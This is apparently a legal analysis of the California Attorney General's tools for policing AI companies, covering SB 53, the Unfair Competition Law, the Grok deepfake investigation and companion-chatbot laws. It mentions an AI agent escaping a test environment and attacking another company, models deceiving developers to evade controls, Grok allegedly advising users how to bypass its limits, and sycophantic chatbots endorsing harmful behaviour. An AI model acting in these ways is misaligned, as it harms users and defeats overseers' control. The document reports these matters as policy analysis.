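Public nuisance law is older and less precisely defined. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything harmful to health, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up, but the law sets no penalty per violation.

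Governments have used the doctrine in cases over products as well as polluted land. Ten California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint, and in 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The case settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a similar case against opioid makers because the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

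An AI case could fail for the same reason. Internal test results might prove that a company knew of a danger, but the office would still have to connect the company's conduct to harm across a community. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that harms many people one at a time interferes with a right they share.

A 2025 law that Attorney General Bonta sponsored increased the penalties under the Cartwright Act, California's ban on price-fixing and similar agreements. It raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to a press release on the page *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). An AI company would risk these penalties only by conspiring with others, so the office can't use the act against a company just for selling a dangerous product.

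The office has a different kind of power over charities. A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors misuse its money, so the law gives that job to the attorney general, who can demand a charity's records, sue its directors and review plans to sell its main assets or move them into a business. Charitable Trusts is one of the 12 sections in the Division of Public Rights, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5.

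This power applies to OpenAI because a nonprofit founded the company and still controls it, which is why Bonta had a say in its 2025 restructuring. A company that needs the attorney general not to oppose a deal may make safety promises that no statute requires, and the office does not first have to prove that the company broke the law. But few AI developers are in that position. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company and not a charity.

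### The 2025 legal advisories

On 13 January 2025 Bonta published two legal advisories on how existing law applies to AI, one for businesses in general and one for health care. Both are based on the principle that using AI does not excuse otherwise illegal conduct. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Artificial Intelligence Legal Advisories* (California State Association of Counties, 2025) quotes the general advisory as saying that AI's involvement is "not a defense to liability under any law".

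The advisory then goes through the existing laws. Using AI to deceive people, or to impersonate a government official on duty, may violate the Unfair Competition Law. The state's privacy act protects personal information stored in an AI system that can output it. Nobody may pass off an undeclared chatbot as human to sell people something or influence their vote. A lender that rejects an applicant with the help of a complex model must still give specific reasons.

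The health care advisory covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that sell them software. It calls on them to test, validate and audit their AI systems, and to tell patients whether their information is used to train AI. CSAC notes that the advisory does not claim to cover every law that might apply.

An advisory cannot create a duty, and courts can disagree with it. It mainly shows companies how the office interprets the law, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. McDermott Will & Schulte, a large law firm, saw something more aggressive, telling clients in *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) that Bonta was willing to "push the limits" of existing law.

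Gizmodo's headline, *California's AG Tells AI Companies Practically Everything They're Doing Might Be Illegal*, went further still. Most of the examples are less dramatic and concern lying, discrimination and misuse of personal data, which were illegal long before chatbots.

### Investigative subpoenas

The office's subpoena power comes from sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code. These sections let the head of a state department require documents, written answers and testimony without first asking a judge, as long as the investigation is within the department's authority.

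A company that receives a subpoena usually negotiates first. Its lawyers may offer fewer documents, ask for more time, or withhold confidential legal advice. If the company refuses outright, the office has to petition a superior court because it cannot punish the company itself. The court orders the company to appear and explain its refusal. If the judge finds the subpoena proper, the company must comply or risk punishment for contempt.

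The test for enforcing an administrative subpoena favours the office. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court upheld one because the agency had authority to make the inquiry, the demand was specific enough and the information was reasonably relevant. A company can sometimes narrow a demand for "all documents" about a model, but it will rarely defeat a careful request for particular test results.

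A company can still delay an investigation for a long time by resisting subpoenas. In November 2019 Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked a San Francisco court to make Facebook answer subpoenas about its privacy practices. By then the investigation was well over a year old. AI products change so quickly that a company that delays for a year may hand over records about a model it has already withdrawn.

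The Government Code also makes it a crime for state officers to disclose confidential business information from such an investigation, except for certain official uses. This gives companies some reassurance about trade secrets, but it also means the law may prevent the office from saying what it has found in an AI investigation.

### SB 53

SB 53 applies to very few companies. The enacted text, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

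The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. This definition does not cover a chatbot that harms one teenager.

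Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide whether their safeguards are good enough to release a model, protect unreleased models from theft and handle risks from using their models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

SB 53 lets each company set its own safety thresholds instead of specifying how safe a model must be, and holds the company liable if it fails to follow its framework. This makes some violations fairly easy to prove, because the office can compare a company's conduct with its written promises. It also gives companies a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. The legislature removed a requirement for independent safety audits, as Cease and colleagues noted, so the office may have to rely on a company's own account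 of its tests.

Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer might therefore not have to report that its AI agent escaped a test environment and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026, if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

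The reports go to Cal OES, which may pass them to "appropriate state agencies" but doesn't have to. The reports are also exempt from the public records law. The office could use a subpoena to ask a company about an incident, but it would first have to know that the incident had happened.

The office can get information directly from whistleblowers. Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to the California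 Legislature.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. The office could probably pursue the others under the unlawful prong of the Unfair Competition Law, which would also let it seek an injunction, a remedy SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide. SB 53 states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which supports this approach, although no court is known to have ruled on it.

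There is no known 2026 amendment to SB 53. In the law's first scheduled review, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. The attorney general's first annual anonymized summary of whistleblower reports is due by the same date, and will be one of the few regular publications about the office's AI work.

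Other measures passed in September 2026 may eventually supply the missing outside checks. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from certain AI audits from 2029. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. If those regulations become binding, the office could enforce them through the unlawful prong.

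### The AI Transparency Act

The AI Transparency Act deals with the origin of images, video and audio. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that it does not cover AI-generated text. The act therefore does not apply to most of what a chatbot writes.

The legislature passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026 and extended it to other businesses, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The version that took effect in August covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required their makers to provide a free detection tool, put a hidden label in the content the systems generated and offer users the option of a visible label.

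That version was in effect for less than two months. SB 1000, signed on 30 September 2026, took effect immediately and removed the one-million-user threshold. The act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public in California can use. In January, when the act covered only the largest systems, the office requested funding for four posts to enforce it, so the same staff may now have many more companies to watch.

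SB 1000 also dropped the visible label. According to the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, visible labels might lead people to assume that anything without one was genuine. The hidden label remains. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), it must identify the company and system version, give the time and date, and show whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be very hard to remove. The free tool lets anyone check a file for the label.

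Under a new procedure, if a company learns that an identifiable business using its system under licence has changed the system so that it breaks the act, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the company must report it to the attorney general, who must set up a way to receive such reports. But companies have no duty to look for violations, so the office may receive few reports.

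From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect and show information about the origin of content, and from 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users add this information to what they record. The device requirement covers only devices first produced for sale in California on or after that date, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*.

A company that violated the California AI Transparency Act as it stood in August owed $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million over a year. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. They could also seek an injunction and legal fees against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Technology for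 disabled people gets extra time to comply, and SB 1000, which also amended this part of the law, provides for a civil action against companies that falsely present a system as such technology.

### Training data and social media warnings

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. The law has no penalty clause and does not say who enforces it. To enforce it, the office would have to treat a missing or false summary as an unlawful or fraudulent business practice.

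AB 56, which Bonta sponsored, applies to social media platforms, so it would affect an AI company only if the company ran one. From 1 January 2027, platforms must show young users a warning about harm to mental health when they first open the service each day, again after three hours of use, and then at least once an hour. The office can use the unlawful prong against a platform that omits the warning.

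No 2026 amendment to AB 2013 or AB 56 has come to light. Separate laws cover sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots.

### How courts count violations

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, and the total penalty for a large AI company depends almost entirely on that definition.

A court can impose up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for two companies that each committed 80 violations is $400,000 in total. If one company misled a million users over a year, the maximum is $2.5 billion when the court counts each user as a violation and $912,500 when it counts each day.

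Courts have counted violations in more than one of these ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false sales pitch, not the false statements in it. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, an appeals court accepted a count based on days. The penalty was about $6.8 million, far less than counting every visitor could have produced.

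The office's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants shows how large the penalties can become. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations, mostly by estimating how often the company had used misleading marketing and instructions, and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced this to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales representatives said to doctors.

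That reduction matters in cases about chatbots, which give different answers to different people. The office can count users fairly easily if it alleges that they all saw the same false safety claim on a sign-up page. But if the deception was in the conversations, the office may need the company's logs, or a reliable sample of them, to show how many people received misleading answers.

A judge decides the number of violations and the amount of the penalty, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury in these cases. The statute requires the judge to consider the company's assets and how serious, persistent and willful its conduct was. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. A $2.5 billion penalty is possible in theory, but these limits would make it hard to defend on appeal unless the harm was also enormous.

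### The objection about fair notice

Companies and their lawyers object that broad old laws give them little warning. A developer can read SB 53 and list what it has to publish, but under a ban on "unfair" practices it may learn only after a lawsuit that a court considers its testing inadequate. It also cannot estimate the penalty, because it is unclear how a court would count violations.

Bonta argues that the same legal duties apply whatever technology a company uses. When he published the advisories, he said that AI may be evolving quickly but California's economy is "not the wild west", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). A company that misleads its customers has broken the law whether it used a newspaper, a website or a chatbot. The laws are deliberately broad, because a list of banned practices would be out of date as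 soon as someone invented a new one.

This answer is convincing for deception. A company doesn't need an AI statute to know that it shouldn't call a product safe when its own tests show otherwise. Courts have also not been very receptive to the objection in such cases. Johnson & Johnson asked the US Supreme Court to consider whether it had fair notice of such large penalties, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2023, which left the penalty standing.

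The objection is stronger when the office relies on unfairness alone. No long-established standard defines how closely a developer should monitor an autonomous AI agent, and the advisories recommend testing systems without specifying how much testing is enough. A company that followed its published framework under SB 53 could reasonably argue that it had done what the legislature asked. *Cel-Tech* gives this argument some support because it bars unfair competition claims over conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a framework without declaring any framework adequate, so this defence would probably fail in most cases.

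More specific laws would give clearer notice, but parts of the industry oppose those too. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditing laws, arguing that California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both.

### The laws compared

In this table, "public prosecutors" means the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers. Penalties are the maximum for each violation unless otherwise noted.

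| Law | Main duty | Penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 | Public prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property, but not for penalties |
| False advertising law | Avoid untrue or misleading statements when selling | $2,500, in addition to any unfair competition penalty | Same as above |
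| Public nuisance | Avoid harming the health or rights of a community | None per violation; a court can order the company to stop or pay for a clean-up | Public prosecutors; private plaintiffs who suffered special harm |
| Charity supervision | Use charitable assets for their stated purpose | Mainly court orders and repayment | Mainly the attorney general |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million, for large frontier developers only | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
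| AI Transparency Act | Label AI images, video and audio; provide a free checking tool | $5,000, with each day counted separately (August 2026 version) | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |
| AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | None of its own; $2,500 through the Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, through the Unfair Competition Law |
| AB 56 | Show young social media users mental health warnings from 2027 | $2,500 through the Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, through the Unfair Competition Law |

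## What has the office done about xAI and Grok?

The office opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later, and was still in talks with it in mid-February. As far as is known, the office has reported no progress since. By early December 2026 it had announced neither a lawsuit nor a settlement, although two other states had sued. No public document assigns the case to the AI program, which Bonta first named about a month after the investigation began.

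### The images

Grok is built into X, Elon Musk's social media platform. From December 2024, paying subscribers could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would publish the result as a reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). X opened image generation to all users a year later. People suing the company say users quickly began giving instructions such as "Remove her clothes." One plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, says she posted a photo of herself fully clothed on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had used it to make and publicly post a new image of her.

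The most widely cited count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. Extrapolating from a sample, it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days from late December. A federal judge's order in Minnesota, quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026), gives 11 days for what is evidently the same study. The longer period must be right, because the study's rate of 190 images a minute reaches 3 million only after 11 days. About 65% of the images in the study were photorealistic and sexualised, which implies that Grok produced roughly 4.6 million images of all kinds.

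The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an unnamed analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

Neither count gives the number of illegal images. Someone in a bikini may be "sexualised" or in "minimal clothing" without being nude, and California's deepfake law covers only nudity and sexual conduct. The counts also can't show which of the people depicted had consented.

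### The letter

Bonta called Grok's role in producing the images "shocking" when he announced the investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). In the letter of 16 January, the office demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit deepfakes of minors or of people who had not consented, and stop helping others to do so. It also demanded an end to all images, real or artificial, that show anyone who appears to be under 18 engaging in sexual conduct. xAI had five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

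The letter cited four sets of laws:

- Civil Code section 1708.86, the deepfake pornography statute
- Penal Code section 311 and the sections after it, on child sexual abuse material
- Penal Code section 647(j)(4), on distributing intimate images without consent
- the Unfair Competition Law

In its press release, the office states that xAI's practices violate California's civil laws, but it also quotes Bonta calling the reported material "potentially illegal" and says xAI "appears to be" facilitating it. The more cautious wording made sense because the investigation was two days old and relied heavily on news reports.

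In the release, the office also criticises Grok's "spicy mode", an explicit-content setting that xAI used in its marketing. Explicit images of invented adults are generally legal, so the mode does not itself prove a violation, but it helps the office argue that xAI chose to offer sexual content and should have expected users to request such content depicting real people.

### What xAI changed

xAI made its first restriction before Bonta announced the investigation. On 8 or 9 January it limited image editing to paying subscribers. Later that month it said it had added measures to reject requests for sexualised images of real people, including edits that put them in bikinis. It also said it blocked such images in places where they are illegal.

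In February, Bonta told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. The article does not say whether he meant images of real people or any sexual content. Only images of real people would clearly contradict what xAI had promised. The office has not published xAI's reply to the letter, so outsiders can't check whether the company met the five-day deadline.

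Virginia and Oregon later alleged that the January fixes did not work. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's complaint alleges users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia also argued that limiting the tool to subscribers had not stopped the images and "simply made that generation profitable". Both states allege that Grok can still produce them and advises users on how to get around its limits. No court has yet tested that claim.

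### California's deepfake statute

California's first law on pornographic deepfakes, passed in 2019, let the people depicted sue anyone who created and intentionally published such material without their consent. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, complained that the law didn't cover companies that helped the makers. Public prosecutors had to rely on general laws with fairly small penalties. Chiu had used those laws to sue "nudify" websites, and he sponsored AB 621 to close these gaps. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill but acknowledged that amendments had improved it.

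Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 621 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, while users were posting large numbers of Grok's images on X. The older version of the law therefore applies to images from the last days of December. That version referred to "audiovisual" works, so it less clearly covers still images, while AB 621 expressly includes images.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), a person or company can be liable for:

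- creating and intentionally disclosing sexually explicit deepfakes of someone who it knows, or should know, did not consent or was a minor
- intentionally disclosing such material made by someone else
- knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding or abetting, either of these

The statute defines consent as a signed agreement in plain language that describes the material. Almost no one whose holiday photo Grok altered could have signed one. But the statute defines nudity narrowly, as showing the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, or a woman's nipple or areola. An image without nudity counts only if it shows sexual conduct from a specified list. Many of the bikini images that caused the outcry therefore fall outside the statute, and the office would have to challenge them under another law, perhaps as an unfair business practice.

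The statute has stricter rules for a "deepfake pornography service", one whose primary purpose is to create this material. The law treats the service's operator as the creator and publisher of the images and presumes they knew there was no consent. A notice telling users not to make such images is no defence. Anyone who helps keep such a service running, for example by hosting its website, is presumed liable if they don't cut it off within 30 days of receiving sufficient evidence from a victim or prosecutor.

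These rules probably do not apply to Grok, because it also answers questions and writes code. The office could argue that spicy mode is a separate service, but it would still have to prove that the mode's main purpose was to make explicit images of real people. The general ban on knowing or reckless help fits better. Sam Dordulian, a former sex-crimes prosecutor in Los Angeles, told CalMatters (2026) that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621.

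Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, can obtain an injunction, legal fees and $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice, without proving that anyone suffered harm. For 1,000 violations, the penalty would be $25 million or $50 million, compared with a maximum of $2.5 million under the Unfair Competition Law. Malice can include "despicable conduct" by a company that knows the probable harm and deliberately fails to prevent it. Victims can sue separately for up to $50,000 per work without proving their losses, or up to $250,000 if there was malice.

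### Who creates the image?

Musk's companies blame users for the sexual images that Grok generates from the photos and instructions they submit. In November 2026 Grok's developer, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that people who made sexual images of minors had done so by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). The company called such material "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent also had no place on X or in Grok. It wanted the users prosecuted and had sued one of them in July.

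The company has a point, because users chose the victims and many plainly meant to humiliate them. It also says it closes offenders' accounts and notifies the police. But Dupré notes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of abuse material in the United States, has said more than 90% of xAI's reports are unusable because they lack key information.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). That could be true even if the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is right, because the children in them may not have been naked. His denial also didn't cover sexualised images of adults.

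The opposing view is that Grok itself creates the undressed images. A class action complaint filed in San José on 23 January, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), describes Grok as a chatbot that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls". Virginia's case focuses more on the company's design choices, alleging that other major developers built their products to refuse sexual images, while xAI told Grok in published instructions to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage.

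Where the image appeared could also affect the result. The statute's first ban requires both creation and disclosure, and "disclose" means making something available to the public. When a user tagged Grok on X, Grok created the picture and posted it, so xAI arguably did both. xAI could answer that an automated reply is not an intentional disclosure. In the separate app, the user receives the picture privately and decides whether to publish it. If the user does, the ban on facilitation would be a more natural basis for xAI's liability, since it does not require the office to prove that xAI created anything. The office would instead need evidence of what the company knew, such as complaints and records of the requests Grok refused. Technical staff could help the office determine from those records whether an engineer had warned of the problem or a simple filter would have stopped it.

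### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's output?

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It does not protect a company for content that the company created or developed, even in part. AB 621, the deepfake statute, exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects, so xAI could defeat an AB 621 claim by showing that the images came from its users.

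xAI could compare Grok to photo-editing software that carries out a user's instructions. But the user supplies a clothed photo and a few words, while the model generates the nude body, which is the part that makes the picture illegal. Courts often ask whether a company "materially contributed" to what was unlawful about the content, and on that test the office seems to have the better argument. X has a stronger claim to immunity for images that users made elsewhere and uploaded themselves.

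No court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers Grok's output. The closest recent ruling concerns Meta. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to social media advertisements for a share-price scam, according to Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*. The ruling suggests that a company can't assume Section 230 covers its model's output, and that the answer may depend on evidence about how the tool works.

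A ruling in California's own case against Meta helps the states on procedure. Meta appealed as soon as a trial judge refused to dismiss some claims under Section 230. In August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed those appeals in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Judge Nguyen, 2026) because it did not yet have jurisdiction. If Bonta sued xAI in federal court in California and defeated a Section 230 defense early on, the company would probably have to keep defending the case instead of pausing it for a long appeal.

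The office could avoid much of the problem by suing over what xAI told the public, because a company's statements about its own product are not user content. Virginia accuses the Musk companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards". A similar claim in California would fall under the fraudulent prong of the Unfair Competition Law, but it would carry the lower penalties.

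### Do later fixes cure past violations?

xAI says it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections once it learned of the misuse. Bonta's answer in February was that stopping would not excuse what had already happened, and the law supports him. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties for past conduct, and AB 621 has no clause that forgives a company for fixing the problem. The 30-day period in AB 621 is for businesses that supply services to deepfake sites.

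Fixing Grok quickly could still reduce what xAI has to pay, because persistent or willful conduct brings a higher penalty. A judge may also see less need for an injunction if the conduct has stopped, which is one reason for the office to seek confirmation that it has. The allegation that Grok can still make these images therefore affects both the possible penalty and the need for an injunction.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, warned investors in a stock market filing in May that spicy mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to MLex (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is not an admission that the company broke the law. But it would make it hard for the company to call any misuse after May unforeseeable.

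### The investigation since February

The Star's report listed California's investigation as still open in April, along with those in Canada, Britain and Brazil. In November, Barmann (2026) wrote in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that Bonta had given no update since January. This overlooks his February comments, but nothing later has come to light. The office has publicised each step of its OpenAI case, so it would almost certainly have announced a lawsuit against xAI or a settlement with it. The investigation may be continuing in private, or it may have lost priority as the OpenAI case grew.

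Governments elsewhere have used stronger measures. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. French prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning in April, but he did not appear. Minnesota banned nudification tools from 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged that law as a violation of free speech, and in September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it while the case continued. He has not yet ruled on the free speech claim.

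Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, an order to stop the conduct, and the companies' profits from it. Both complaints rely heavily on published journalism, which suggests that a state can at least start such a case without obtaining a company's internal records. News reports on the two lawsuits describe several other actions against Musk's companies but no fine or settlement. So many governments were pressing xAI in January that it is impossible to tell how much Bonta's letter contributed to the restrictions.

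Private plaintiffs have brought a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in San José. In September, the judge refused xAI's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Any evidence made public in that case could also help the office.

Bonta still has time to sue. Claims under the deepfake statute expire three years after someone discovered the image or should have discovered it, which for many of these images means January 2029. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years. Both deadlines fall within Bonta's second full term.

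## What has the office done about chatbots that talk to children?

The office has warned AI companies about how their chatbots interact with children, met OpenAI's leaders, supported a strict bill that the governor vetoed, and opposed the sale of private chats from the chatbot company Character.AI. It is not known to have sued any company over a chatbot's conversations with a child. No public document links this work to the AI program, and the first warnings came about six months before Bonta named the program.

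### The cases behind the concern

In February 2026, Bonta condemned chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or give them advice on suicide. Families have alleged both harms in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from them and helped him plan his death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in 2023. Her family alleges that chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, drew her into "hypersexual conversations" and encouraged her isolation.

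Roughly half of teenagers say they have used companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The committee's staff attribute part of the chatbots' danger to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Training a model on human feedback can make it sycophantic because people often reward answers that support what they already think. The staff cite a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. Sycophancy is much more dangerous when a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts.

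### Letters and a meeting with OpenAI

In the weeks before 12 September 2025, Bonta warned 12 of the largest AI companies about their legal responsibility to children as consumers, according to his office. He was responding to reports of sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. On 5 September, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board about how the company's products interacted with users, especially children. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, and both officials were then reviewing its plan to restructure.

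Bonta also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior executives that month. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* reports that he came away "encouraged" and thought Altman was "authentically committed" to fixing the problems the office had raised. OpenAI had announced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and was working on software to predict a user's age. Bonta wanted the company to go further and verify ages. He accepted that perfection was "impossible" but called Raine's death "avoidable".

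Bonta pointed out that the company also had to get through the restructuring review, which gave it another reason to cooperate. A company with no pending deal might respond less readily to a letter.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI developers, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI. The letter described parents' reports of chatbots that posed as adults and pursued romances with children, or told a child how to hide having stopped psychiatric medication. It asked for 16 safeguards, including independent audits and a way to recall a model if the company could not stop its harmful outputs. The privacy committee quotes the letter but doesn't name its signatories, so its account doesn't establish whether Bonta signed.

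### The companion chatbot law

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025. It covers any "operator" that makes a companion chatbot platform available to someone in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. It has no general exemption for all-purpose assistants, and the committee's staff think ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can qualify.

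If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

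When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

The word "knows" weakens the law, because children lie about their age and a company can avoid asking. A separate law, AB 1043, should make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know a user was a child. Starting in 2027, parents can set a child's age range on a phone or computer, and app developers must treat that range as the main evidence of the user's age.

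From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. These reports do not go to the attorney general. The enforcement clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers only people injured by a violation, who can seek an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. To enforce the law, the attorney general would have to use the unlawful prong of the Unfair Competition Law, as with the training data law.

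### The bill Newsom vetoed

Bonta had supported a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 243 mostly requires warnings and protocols, but AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or of having sexually explicit exchanges. The attorney general could have sued for civil penalties, and a child who suffered actual harm could also have sued, according to Legilist.

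Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill throughout. The Senate narrowed it to companion chatbots and the most harmful behaviour, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He called the conduct it addressed "abhorrent" but feared the bill would amount to a total ban on minors using the technology.

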